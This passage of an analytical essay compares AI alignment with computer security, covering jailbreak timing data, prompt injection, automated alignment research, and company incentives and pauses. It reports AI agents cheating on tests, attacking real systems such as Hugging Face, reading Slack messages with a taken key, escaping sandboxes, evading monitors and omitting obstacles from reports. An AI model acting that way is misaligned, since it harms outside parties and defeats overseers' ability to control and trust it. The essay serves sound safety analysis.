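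Defences also make models less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that 98 defended models were on average 12 points less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images than the best undefended model, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or similar design. The loss is much larger for models whose robustness is proven. One model from 2020 on the leaderboard has a proven accuracy of 32% under attack but classifies only 45% of ordinary images correctly.

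This history helps separate technical difficulty from some of the other causes of insecurity. Researchers trained new models for their experiments, so they had almost no old code to protect, and they could easily test any defence. Weak incentives are harder to rule out, since nobody loses money when a computer mislabels a picture of a cat, and a researcher can publish a defence that later fails. But the thousands of papers on the problem suggest that researchers cared about solving it. The most likely explanation is that it's intrinsically hard to make a model behave correctly on inputs chosen to fool it.

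How much this matters for alignment depends on whether alignment includes the same problem. Carlini thought the task might have been too hard because it gave the attacker full access to the model, and he advised alignment researchers to choose problems where the attacker doesn't have that access. He also argued that if a determined attacker can't make a model fail, it won't fail by accident either. That's right, but an attacker's success is little evidence of how often a model fails by accident.

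For tasks that do include an attacker, Carlini expected alignment to be harder. Nobody can write a formula that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for a bomb and 0 otherwise. Researchers use substitutes, such as the probability that the reply starts with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb", but a model can give the instructions without starting that way. Text offers an attacker fewer possible changes than an image, so Carlini thought text might be easier to defend. But he knew of nobody who could reliably tell whether a defence for a language model worked.

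### If we can't even secure a website

*Security Mindset*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by someone who had worked in computer security since 2000, draws a much gloomier lesson from software. (A security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a design fail, and distrusting the design until there is a reason they can't.) The post says we still haven't managed to secure software, even though doing so is probably "several magnitudes of difficulty easier" than alignment.

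This argument works only if software security failed because it was too hard. If developers had other priorities and skipped security work they could have done, their failure doesn't show that a harder problem like alignment can't be solved.

The post itself contains evidence that technical difficulty wasn't the main reason. Its author found that support from an organisation's leaders, which the post equates with incentives, was the most reliable predictor of how many security defects its software had. Consumers often bore the costs of a break-in. One client had the same flaw every year because it kept blocking the latest attack instead of using the correct fix. The author had also found ways to make it impossible for developers to introduce about 80% of web vulnerabilities. That is close to the share of exploited flaws on MITRE's list that have general remedies, although the two figures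 measure different things.

So the record of software security is much weaker evidence about alignment than the post claims. The other 20% or so of vulnerabilities are better evidence, because people didn't find a general remedy for them in two decades of experience.

The post makes two further points that don't depend on why software failed. First, the industry needed to see many examples of the flaw in that client's website before it understood the correct fix, and people may not get many chances to learn from failures of a very powerful AI. Second, the best remedies stopped programmers from using dangerous operations, such as managing memory directly in web programs. The author doubted that AI researchers would accept comparable limits on their systems.

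### Where a near miss is good enough

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, thinks computer security is a poor guide to alignment. He argues that developers can shape a model's behaviour directly, by rewarding good actions and adjusting the model to make those actions more likely. He concedes that this isn't easy, partly because developers often use a second model to give the rewards and don't know exactly what it rewards.

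He also argues that neural networks are less brittle than most engineered things. You can usually double a model's size or its training data without harm, while a rocket with fuel tanks twice the size would explode. The server with the 64-byte buffer was brittle, because one missing comparison gave a stranger control of the whole machine.

The target for alignment may also be broad. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty about how to behave well. Decent people have different values, and Pope thinks that enough pain or hunger would make any of them behave badly, but we don't conclude that they are all misaligned. A decent person tries to avoid such situations, and a model could do the same even if it couldn't withstand every possible input.

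The argument about brittleness is the weakest of these. A critic replied that the rocket comparison was about steering, and that a rocket with twice the planned thrust may fly well but still miss the moon. Likewise, a larger model that still works may be better at pursuing the wrong thing. The classifier with 3,072 numbers also shows that a model can tolerate random errors and still be very sensitive to deliberately chosen ones.

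The argument about a broad target is stronger, but "good enough" could describe either training runs or conversations. Pope says that a technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time is close to a full solution. That may be true if 99 training runs in 100 produce a trustworthy AI and nothing in the training works against the technique. But a model that behaves well in 99% of conversations would still behave badly in 100,000 out of ten million. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the model does in those conversations, which could range from flattering someone to helping build a weapon.

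### Ten failures that already had tests

Pope's point about shaping behaviour directly is the easiest to test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures. These included sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception, jailbreaks (getting a model to do what it was trained to refuse) and prompt injection (getting a model to follow instructions hidden in text it reads).

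For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. They then saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a result from 40% to 70% counted as 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

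For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to work with, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't test their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

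These improvements are too small to suggest that known alignment failures are like memory errors, a class of bug that developers can remove once they decide to. Android's Rust code has almost no known memory errors, whereas the complete set of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparisons on sycophancy. Training also makes bad behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The agents' work is closer to a fast, cheap version of "penetrate and patch". An important difference is that this training also improved results on tests nobody had used to develop it, whereas a software patch usually fixes one flaw. But the tests were probably easier than the ones Carlini had in mind. An automated auditor tried to provoke the models in conversations of up to five turns, and the trained models did better on almost every failure, but an attacker who studied the finished model might have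 done more damage.

Reducing one failure can also make another worse, so Chen and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, with some 2,400 training examples, the agent raised the model's score in the automated audit to 65%, though part of that score was due to alignment training the early version had already had. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

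Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts was among the reported methods, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The main limit is that all ten failures already had tests. A memory-safe language prevents even overflows that nobody has discovered, but the agents could only improve behaviour that somebody had thought to measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

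## Who is the adversary in alignment?

The automated auditor in those experiments stopped after five turns of conversation. A real attacker can keep trying for weeks and change method after every failure. Whether the attacker explanation for insecure software also applies to alignment depends on who, if anyone, would attack an AI system that persistently.

The adversary could be a user who wants help the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a poison. It could also be a stranger who plants instructions in an email or web page that somebody's AI assistant will read, or the model itself, if training has given it aims that differ from its developers'. Users and strangers already attack AI systems. Nobody has shown that any current model opposes its developers, and researchers disagree about whether to plan for one that does.

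### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that gets past a company's safeguards on a whole range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The second model took them more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

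In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, reports large differences between kinds of request. In 2026 the team developed a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| Model | Forbidden requests | Expert time |
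|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| A leading model released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model in Davies's figures | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours |

The last figure concerns hacking and the seven hours concerned biology, so comparing them doesn't show that progress has stopped. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the test, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. As of December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

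AISI's experts needed 30 times as long to get a model to answer biological requests as to get the same model to answer others, so differences between attackers can't explain the gap. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Some requests may also be easier to refuse than others. A company can refuse most questions about making pathogens without losing many honest customers, but security staff routinely need to ask about hacking.

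Expert hours may soon be a poor measure because attacks can be automated, which is also why the cost of finding software flaws changed in 2026. In February AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes researchers sending thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused to help, until it gave them the recipe for a lethal mixture. Researchers who adapt their attack to a particular defence have defeated most published defences.

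Companies are improving the models too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts designed to beat earlier models, so those models do badly on them.

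An attacker can also try again, so even a model that refuses most harmful requests can fail against a patient attacker. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that screen for harmful requests.

### Instructions in somebody else's email

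Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to summarise her unread email, and one message contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to forward her latest bank statement to a stranger. This is called a prompt injection. The model receives her request and the stranger's message as parts of one text, and it may follow either.

In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that prompt injection may never go away completely. It compared the problem with injection flaws in databases, which programmers can prevent by keeping commands separate from users' text. A language model has no such boundary, because it generates each piece of text from everything that comes before it. Developers can only train it to give some parts less authority. The agency therefore advised designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage they can do.

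This diagnosis is one of intrinsic difficulty, because the weakness would exist without any attackers. A firm boundary wouldn't fully solve the problem. If the woman says "do what Maria asks in her email", she wants the assistant to follow instructions in somebody else's text. Someone still has to specify which of Maria's requests the assistant should obey, and the woman may not have thought about the one that involves her bank statement.

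Training can make injections much less likely to work. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for the earlier model, so failures became 18 times rarer. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, tried 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% with Sol.

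That's a large improvement, but these attacks cost very little to repeat. At OpenAI's failure rate, someone who sent equally good injections to 1,000 assistants would still expect about two to succeed. In Herley's terms, the attack scales, and one stolen bank statement may be worth more than all the emails cost to send. An assistant that needs its owner's approval to send anything protects her better, because she can still refuse to send the message after an injection succeeds. It is also less useful, which may be why people give their assistants more freedom.

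### Does training think back?

The argument about the third candidate began well before today's models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out his view in two fictional dialogues in 2017. In one of them, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security expert explains to a philanthropist why a system that never fails on random inputs can fail at once when somebody searches for a bad one. But she adds that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Any process that selects strongly for some result can push a system into states its designer never imagined, even if nobody means harm.

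The expert distinguishes a security mindset from ordinary paranoia, her term for imagining attacks and blocking them. A paranoid programmer might encrypt the file of users' passwords and hide the key elsewhere on the computer. But the computer can still decrypt the file, so an intruder may be able to make it do so. Someone with a security mindset would store only a hash of each password, a number that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to turn back into it. The computer can check a login by comparing hashes, and security no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Weak passwords remain a problem, because an intruder can guess them and compare their hashes with those in the file.

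Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to an AI that might improve itself overnight. When told that it was unlikely to improve very fast, he answered that a design shouldn't depend on being right about that. The system should measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a person has checked it. More generally, he thought that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, and that a system is badly designed if it is safe only because it hasn't yet found a way to do harm.

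The second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, argues that nobody can add this kind of robustness to a new and complicated system at the end of development. The expert expects a careful project to take at least 50% longer than a careless one, or two years longer if that is less. She also says that no method will ever make secure software faster to write than insecure software. Google's experience with Rust is evidence against this for memory errors, because its Rust changes had far fewer of them than its C++ changes and spent less time in review.

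In 2023, Quintin Pope rejected the comparison between alignment and security. He argued that a security filter that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers abandon the methods that fail, whereas the training process doesn't adapt to defeat techniques for instilling good values. Users try to jailbreak ChatGPT, but ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards its own weak points. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI, once built, would be an adversary and would call for a security mindset, but he wants researchers to concentrate on not building one.

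One critic answered that training is a search for whatever scores well, so developers need a security mindset when they decide what to score. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* extends this argument to the assumptions developers make about training, for example that their graders will recognise bad work. The more capable the learner, the more likely it is to find cases where an assumption is false. If one is false, developers who set out to build a strong learner would be safer with a weaker one. They are then in the same position as someone facing an adversary, even if the learner isn't hostile.

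The post gives an example from biology, in which Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations that had few adults. Some populations responded by breeding less, as one might hope. Others developed more slowly, and in some the insects ate more of the eggs and larvae. Wade had selected for few adults, and evolution could produce that in several ways without trying to thwart him.

The same thing can happen with a model that writes software. Suppose it writes 1,000 programs, 100 of which have a vulnerability, and the grader catches 95 of those. The grader rewards the 900 sound programs and the five whose flaws it missed. If training makes the model write only programs like the ones the grader rewarded, the share with a flaw falls from 10% to about 0.6%, but the grader can't detect any of the flaws that remain. If leaving out a check makes a program faster, and the grader rewards speed,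 the five flawed programs will score higher than the sound ones. Further training will then make hidden flaws more common.

A commenter objected that a false assumption can do damage whether or not the system discovers it, as in a badly designed nuclear reactor. An intelligent system might also notice a false assumption and do nothing about it, or tell somebody. Both points are fair, but the rejoinder holds even if the model discovers nothing. In the example, training would favour the flaws that the grader misses even if the model had no idea that its programs were flawed.

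Training resembles an adaptive attacker in one respect. If developers fix one hole in the scoring, training may exploit the next. But training responds only to the score, so it doesn't reward a model for behaving well in a test that doesn't affect the score, or for saving a trick for later. An opponent would do both if that served its aims, so researchers can look for these behaviors as signs of one.

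### Models that recognise a test

An opponent inside the model would want to behave well during tests, so it would have to recognise them, and models now often do. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, examined a nearly finished version of Astra and read its written reasoning. According to OpenAI, Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 with the same amount of reasoning. With maximum reasoning, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

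Apollo's caution makes sense, though the written mentions of tests would be manageable on their own. If Astra behaved perfectly in the 50.6% of samples where it mentioned a test, and failed to recognise the others as tests, it would misbehave in real use only about twice as often as measured. It would be a harder problem if Astra recognised tests without saying so in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than Sol could, and could do harder tasks without writing any reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. In one test, just mentioning a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning.

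Other results count against the idea that Astra behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and Sol, and used an automated monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

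Recognising a test isn't hostile in itself, since many tests are a little artificial and a capable model will notice. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks a computer network is fake may be more willing to attack it. AISI ran into this problem when it put Astra in simulated hacking exercises. Astra sometimes attacked simulated outside organisations that weren't part of the exercise, but it also often considered that the whole setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. AISI doesn't yet know how much these suspicions affected Astra's behaviour.

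### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on difficult hacking exercises carried out real attacks, breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. Because of what it observed, OpenAI began testing how agents with separate tasks find one another and coordinate. On problems very similar to those involved in the break-in, Sol's reasoning included speculation about other agents and contacting them in 43% of a sample of runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. OpenAI describes the break-in as a more severe case of a common fault, in which models are too eager to finish a task and treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

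On that reading, the agents were still pursuing the task OpenAI had given them, using methods it would never have allowed. Their aim made little difference to Hugging Face, because its computers still faced capable intruders, and a defence designed for random faults would have been useless against them. Yudkowsky's expert was right that optimisation can have the same effect as an adversary.

Other developers' models have done similar things. AISI reported in July that it found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. During one of AISI's routine tests, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In that incident Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. In October AISI published an investigation into why the model did this.

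In AISI's simulated exercises, a clearer rule usually stopped the agents from attacking outside targets. Astra made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. A clearer rule shouldn't stop opponents with aims of their own. The two remaining cases are still worrying, because nobody could mistake those instructions for permission.

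Training also changed the behaviour. After the break-in, OpenAI took some of the hardest hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the intended problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says it hadn't trained Astra on such planted answers, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result covers only two planted services, and Astra's reasoning often considered whether the exercise was deliberately impossible. The improvement also didn't guarantee that later models would behave the same way, since OpenAI reportedly shelved a successor that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

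The replayed coding tasks included other cases of the same overeagerness. In one, Astra had to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, it took a secret key from the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI's monitor has a higher category for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model triggered it.

Most of this evidence points to badly aimed optimisation. It doesn't rule out an opponent, because one that hid well would leave much the same record, and people infer motives largely from models' written reasoning, which may become less reliable. But clear rules and further training made a large difference, and there is no sign of an aim that persisted across different tasks. On current evidence, developers aren't facing an enemy, as Pope argues, but Yudkowsky is right that this is no reason to relax.

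### An attacker that developers can retrain

The attacker explanation applies fully to users who want forbidden help and strangers who plant instructions. They adapt and need only one success, so a defence that works 99% of the time may not be enough. But as in software, they mostly exploit weaknesses they didn't create. The difference between five hours and ten minutes on the same model suggests that developers' priorities determine how many weaknesses there are.

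The comparison with a human attacker applies to the model only if somebody builds one with lasting aims that conflict with the developers'. Until then, the pressure to exploit weaknesses comes from training, which developers can change. OpenAI could train a successor that didn't use the planted answers, whereas British banks couldn't retrain the people who copied their customers' cards. Attacking one's own model is still useful because, as Carlini argued, it helps estimate the worst case.

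If somebody did build such a model, the comparison with software security might be too optimistic. Paddy had to get into the army's computer from outside. A misaligned model might already be inside, with passwords and permission to change the code, and it could wait for a good moment to act. Developers could also create such a model without noticing. If they penalise only the misconduct they detect, they are in the same position as the grader with the 1,000 programs. Misconduct becomes rarer and their test results improve, but they can't see the misconduct that remains.

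## Would installed systems and weak incentives make misalignment last?

A developer that finds misconduct in its model can withdraw the model from all its customers at once, which the maker of the hospital scanner couldn't do with the machine in the basement. But misalignment can still last if the next model has the same fault, or if the developer gains too little from fixing the fault.

### Fourteen months on sale

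OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, on 5 February 2026, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Model Lifecycle* (2026). On 1 October OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that it would shut the model down on 1 April 2027, just under 14 months after its release. Microsoft supported Windows 10 for ten years, and many owners were still using it when support ended.

Nobody can keep using GPT-5.3-Codex in that way, because it runs on OpenAI's computers. From April, requests for it will return an error, and versions that customers have fine-tuned will stop working on the same schedule. AI developers also have a financial reason to retire old models, which take up expensive chips, whereas Microsoft pays nothing when a customer keeps running an old copy of Windows. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping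 models available as the reason for retiring them.

A developer can also correct a model without retiring it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Because the new version flattered people too much, OpenAI began to undo the update three days later, and users didn't have to install anything.

Withdrawal is less uniform when other companies resell a model. GitHub (2026) set 1 September as the date to drop Claude Opus 4.5 from its programming assistant. But according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, developers who connect to the model directly weren't told until 23 November that Anthropic would retire it.

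A bigger limitation is that the replacement model may be no better aligned, even though OpenAI can send it to every user in a day. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a safety report, which the AI commentator Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

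### Copies, data and habits

Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can run the model on their own computer. Nobody can recall those copies. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to download it, and someone who uses the old version to write scams won't download the new one.

These copies of old models are legacy systems, like old devices. They are worse in one respect, because the owner of an unpatched scanner is among the people at risk, while the owner of an old model can train it to stop refusing requests and use it against others. Old models fall behind newer ones, which helps when defenders use the newer ones, but a better model doesn't make an old model's instructions for making a poison less dangerous.

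Training data is more like old code, since developers reuse a lot of it from one model to the next. Several models can learn the same mistake from one batch of badly graded answers. Anthropic also uses Claude to help build its successors. In its IPO filing, the company warns that models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

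How long such a flaw lasts depends on how much of it each new model inherits. If, hypothetically, each model inherited 80% of the flaw and a company released a new model every six months, about half of the flaw would be gone after 18 months. By comparison, flaws in open-source software have a half-life of almost three years. But if each model inherited the whole flaw, it would last as long as the company kept using the data, however quickly it replaced its models.

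Training methods can reproduce old flaws in new models, much as an old programming language can in new code. If a company threw away all its data but still rewarded whatever pleased its graders, its new model would learn to flatter. Similarly, the scanner's programmers forgot the length check again when they wrote new C code.

Products can depend on a model's habits the way programs depend on old interfaces. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned people who automate their work with Make that any routine using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Switching is easy if the new model behaves like the old one. But suppose an insurer has a model send letters to customers overnight, and the corrected model stops to ask permission first. No letters go out, and the insurer wants the old behaviour back.

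Ordinary users get attached to a model's habits too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Some users missed its warmth, which was hard to separate from its tendency to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

A determined developer could eventually change its data, its methods and even its customers' habits, but it could do nothing about weights it had already published.

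AI companies also depend on ordinary old software to contain their models. In October OpenAI disclosed a flaw it had found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing its own defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's programmers had fixed the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a vulnerability, but hadn't released a new version at the time.

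### What customers will pay for

People who buy software rarely notice poor security until somebody breaks in, but they soon notice when an AI model doesn't do what they asked. A programming assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug annoys the customer who pays for it. Developers therefore make money from much of the work on alignment, whereas software makers often made none from improving security. Customers can also reward bad behavior, as users who liked GPT-4o's flattery did.

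Developers have much less incentive to fix rare failures. Suppose one company's model does something disastrous in one task in a million, and a rival's does so in one in 100,000. A customer who gives a model 1,000 tasks a year has a 0.1% chance of seeing such a failure with the better model and a 1% chance with the worse one. About 99% of the worse model's customers see no such failure that year, so few of them would pay extra to switch. The developers see millions of tasks and may well know which model is safer, just as the sellers in Akerlof's used-car example know which cars are bad when buyers don't.

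Shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth, so most of the cost of a severe failure falls on other people. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 trillion of damage, and a precaution that costs $5 billion a year would remove the risk. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, so the precaution is worth paying for from society's point of view. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, roughly the value investors expected Anthropic to have, its shareholders' expected loss is at most $1 billion a year, which makes them at least $4 billion a year better off without the precaution.

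Damage to a company's reputation may not make up for weak incentives. *Security Mindset* cites the retailer TJX, which suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but whose share price quickly recovered.

AI companies differ from the maker of a refrigeration controller in that their executives and staff would be among the victims of the worst disasters, and some of the companies have tried to protect themselves from shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. A single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. So executives who want to spend money on safety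 are hard to vote out. But nothing obliges them to spend any particular amount, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

Anthropic also warns investors that failing to manage AI safety could hurt its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a related warning that a serious accident with anyone's AI could bring a public backlash against the whole industry. This gives Anthropic a reason to want its rivals to be careful. It also means each company gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

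Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is written for investors, so its focus on them isn't good evidence about Anthropic's priorities. But companies don't have to file a similar document for the public under the same threat of lawsuits.

### Promises and pauses

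Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing powerful models, included a promise to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards. Anthropic then rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company evidently keeps a voluntary promise only as long as it thinks it can do so without too much harm to its business. The change doesn't show that Anthropic stopped being careful, though. In November the company said it had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to improve security.

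OpenAI, by contrast, paused training without a regulator telling it to. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

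During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some got out of their sandboxes and reached the live internet, and some found ways to contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October with no internet access for the models. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, said they had found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored during an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

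The pauses show that a leading company will give up some time for safety. But both came after a model had got out, and the repairs were mostly to containment, which limits what a misaligned model can do but doesn't make it better aligned. We don't know whether OpenAI would stop for months over a danger that hadn't yet caused an incident.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more. In late September the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now uses safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough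 for a particular use, and that these requirements slow its releases.

A company that only wanted to ship quickly would have released GPT-6.1. But business customers would have complained about both faults OpenAI named, so its decision to hold the model back is weak evidence that it would do the same for faults customers can't see. Since GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, it's unclear whether the delay improved alignment or just kept it from getting worse.

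### Slowing down together

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but added that this didn't mean halting training. Both statements appear in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a piece skeptical of such warnings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the company's filing as a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

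A company might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Suppose two companies each sell $10 billion of AI a year. If only one races ahead, it takes $4 billion of sales from the other. Each company that races also adds accident risk that costs each company an average of $3 billion a year.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | $10bn | $3bn |
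| Company races | $11bn | $4bn |

The table gives the company's sales minus its own expected losses. Whatever the rival does, the company earns $1 billion more by racing, so both race and end up with $4 billion instead of $10 billion. An agreement would make both richer, provided each could check that the other was keeping it.

Amodei's call is consistent with this, but a company might also ask for limits to protect its lead. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety worries to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on the most powerful systems until developers have reliable ways to control them. His proposal doesn't commit any company to stop, as Exame's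 *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes.

The nearest thing to an agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that six companies signed on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to make sure the controls work, external audits, and reviews by an independent committee of the board. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

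On 3 December the companies agreed with the government to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January. The accord could keep a company that pays for audits from falling behind one that doesn't, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down. The companies hire their own auditors, as software makers do under the Common Criteria. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who can do them.

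Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that any of this is enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and some feared that executives would put profits first. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what they saw. Others inside the companies think the problem is fixable.

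One option under debate is for AI companies to keep their most powerful models internal. This would stop outsiders from misusing the models, but it would also remove the customers whose complaints give developers their best reason to make models behave well. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Laws that apply to the developers

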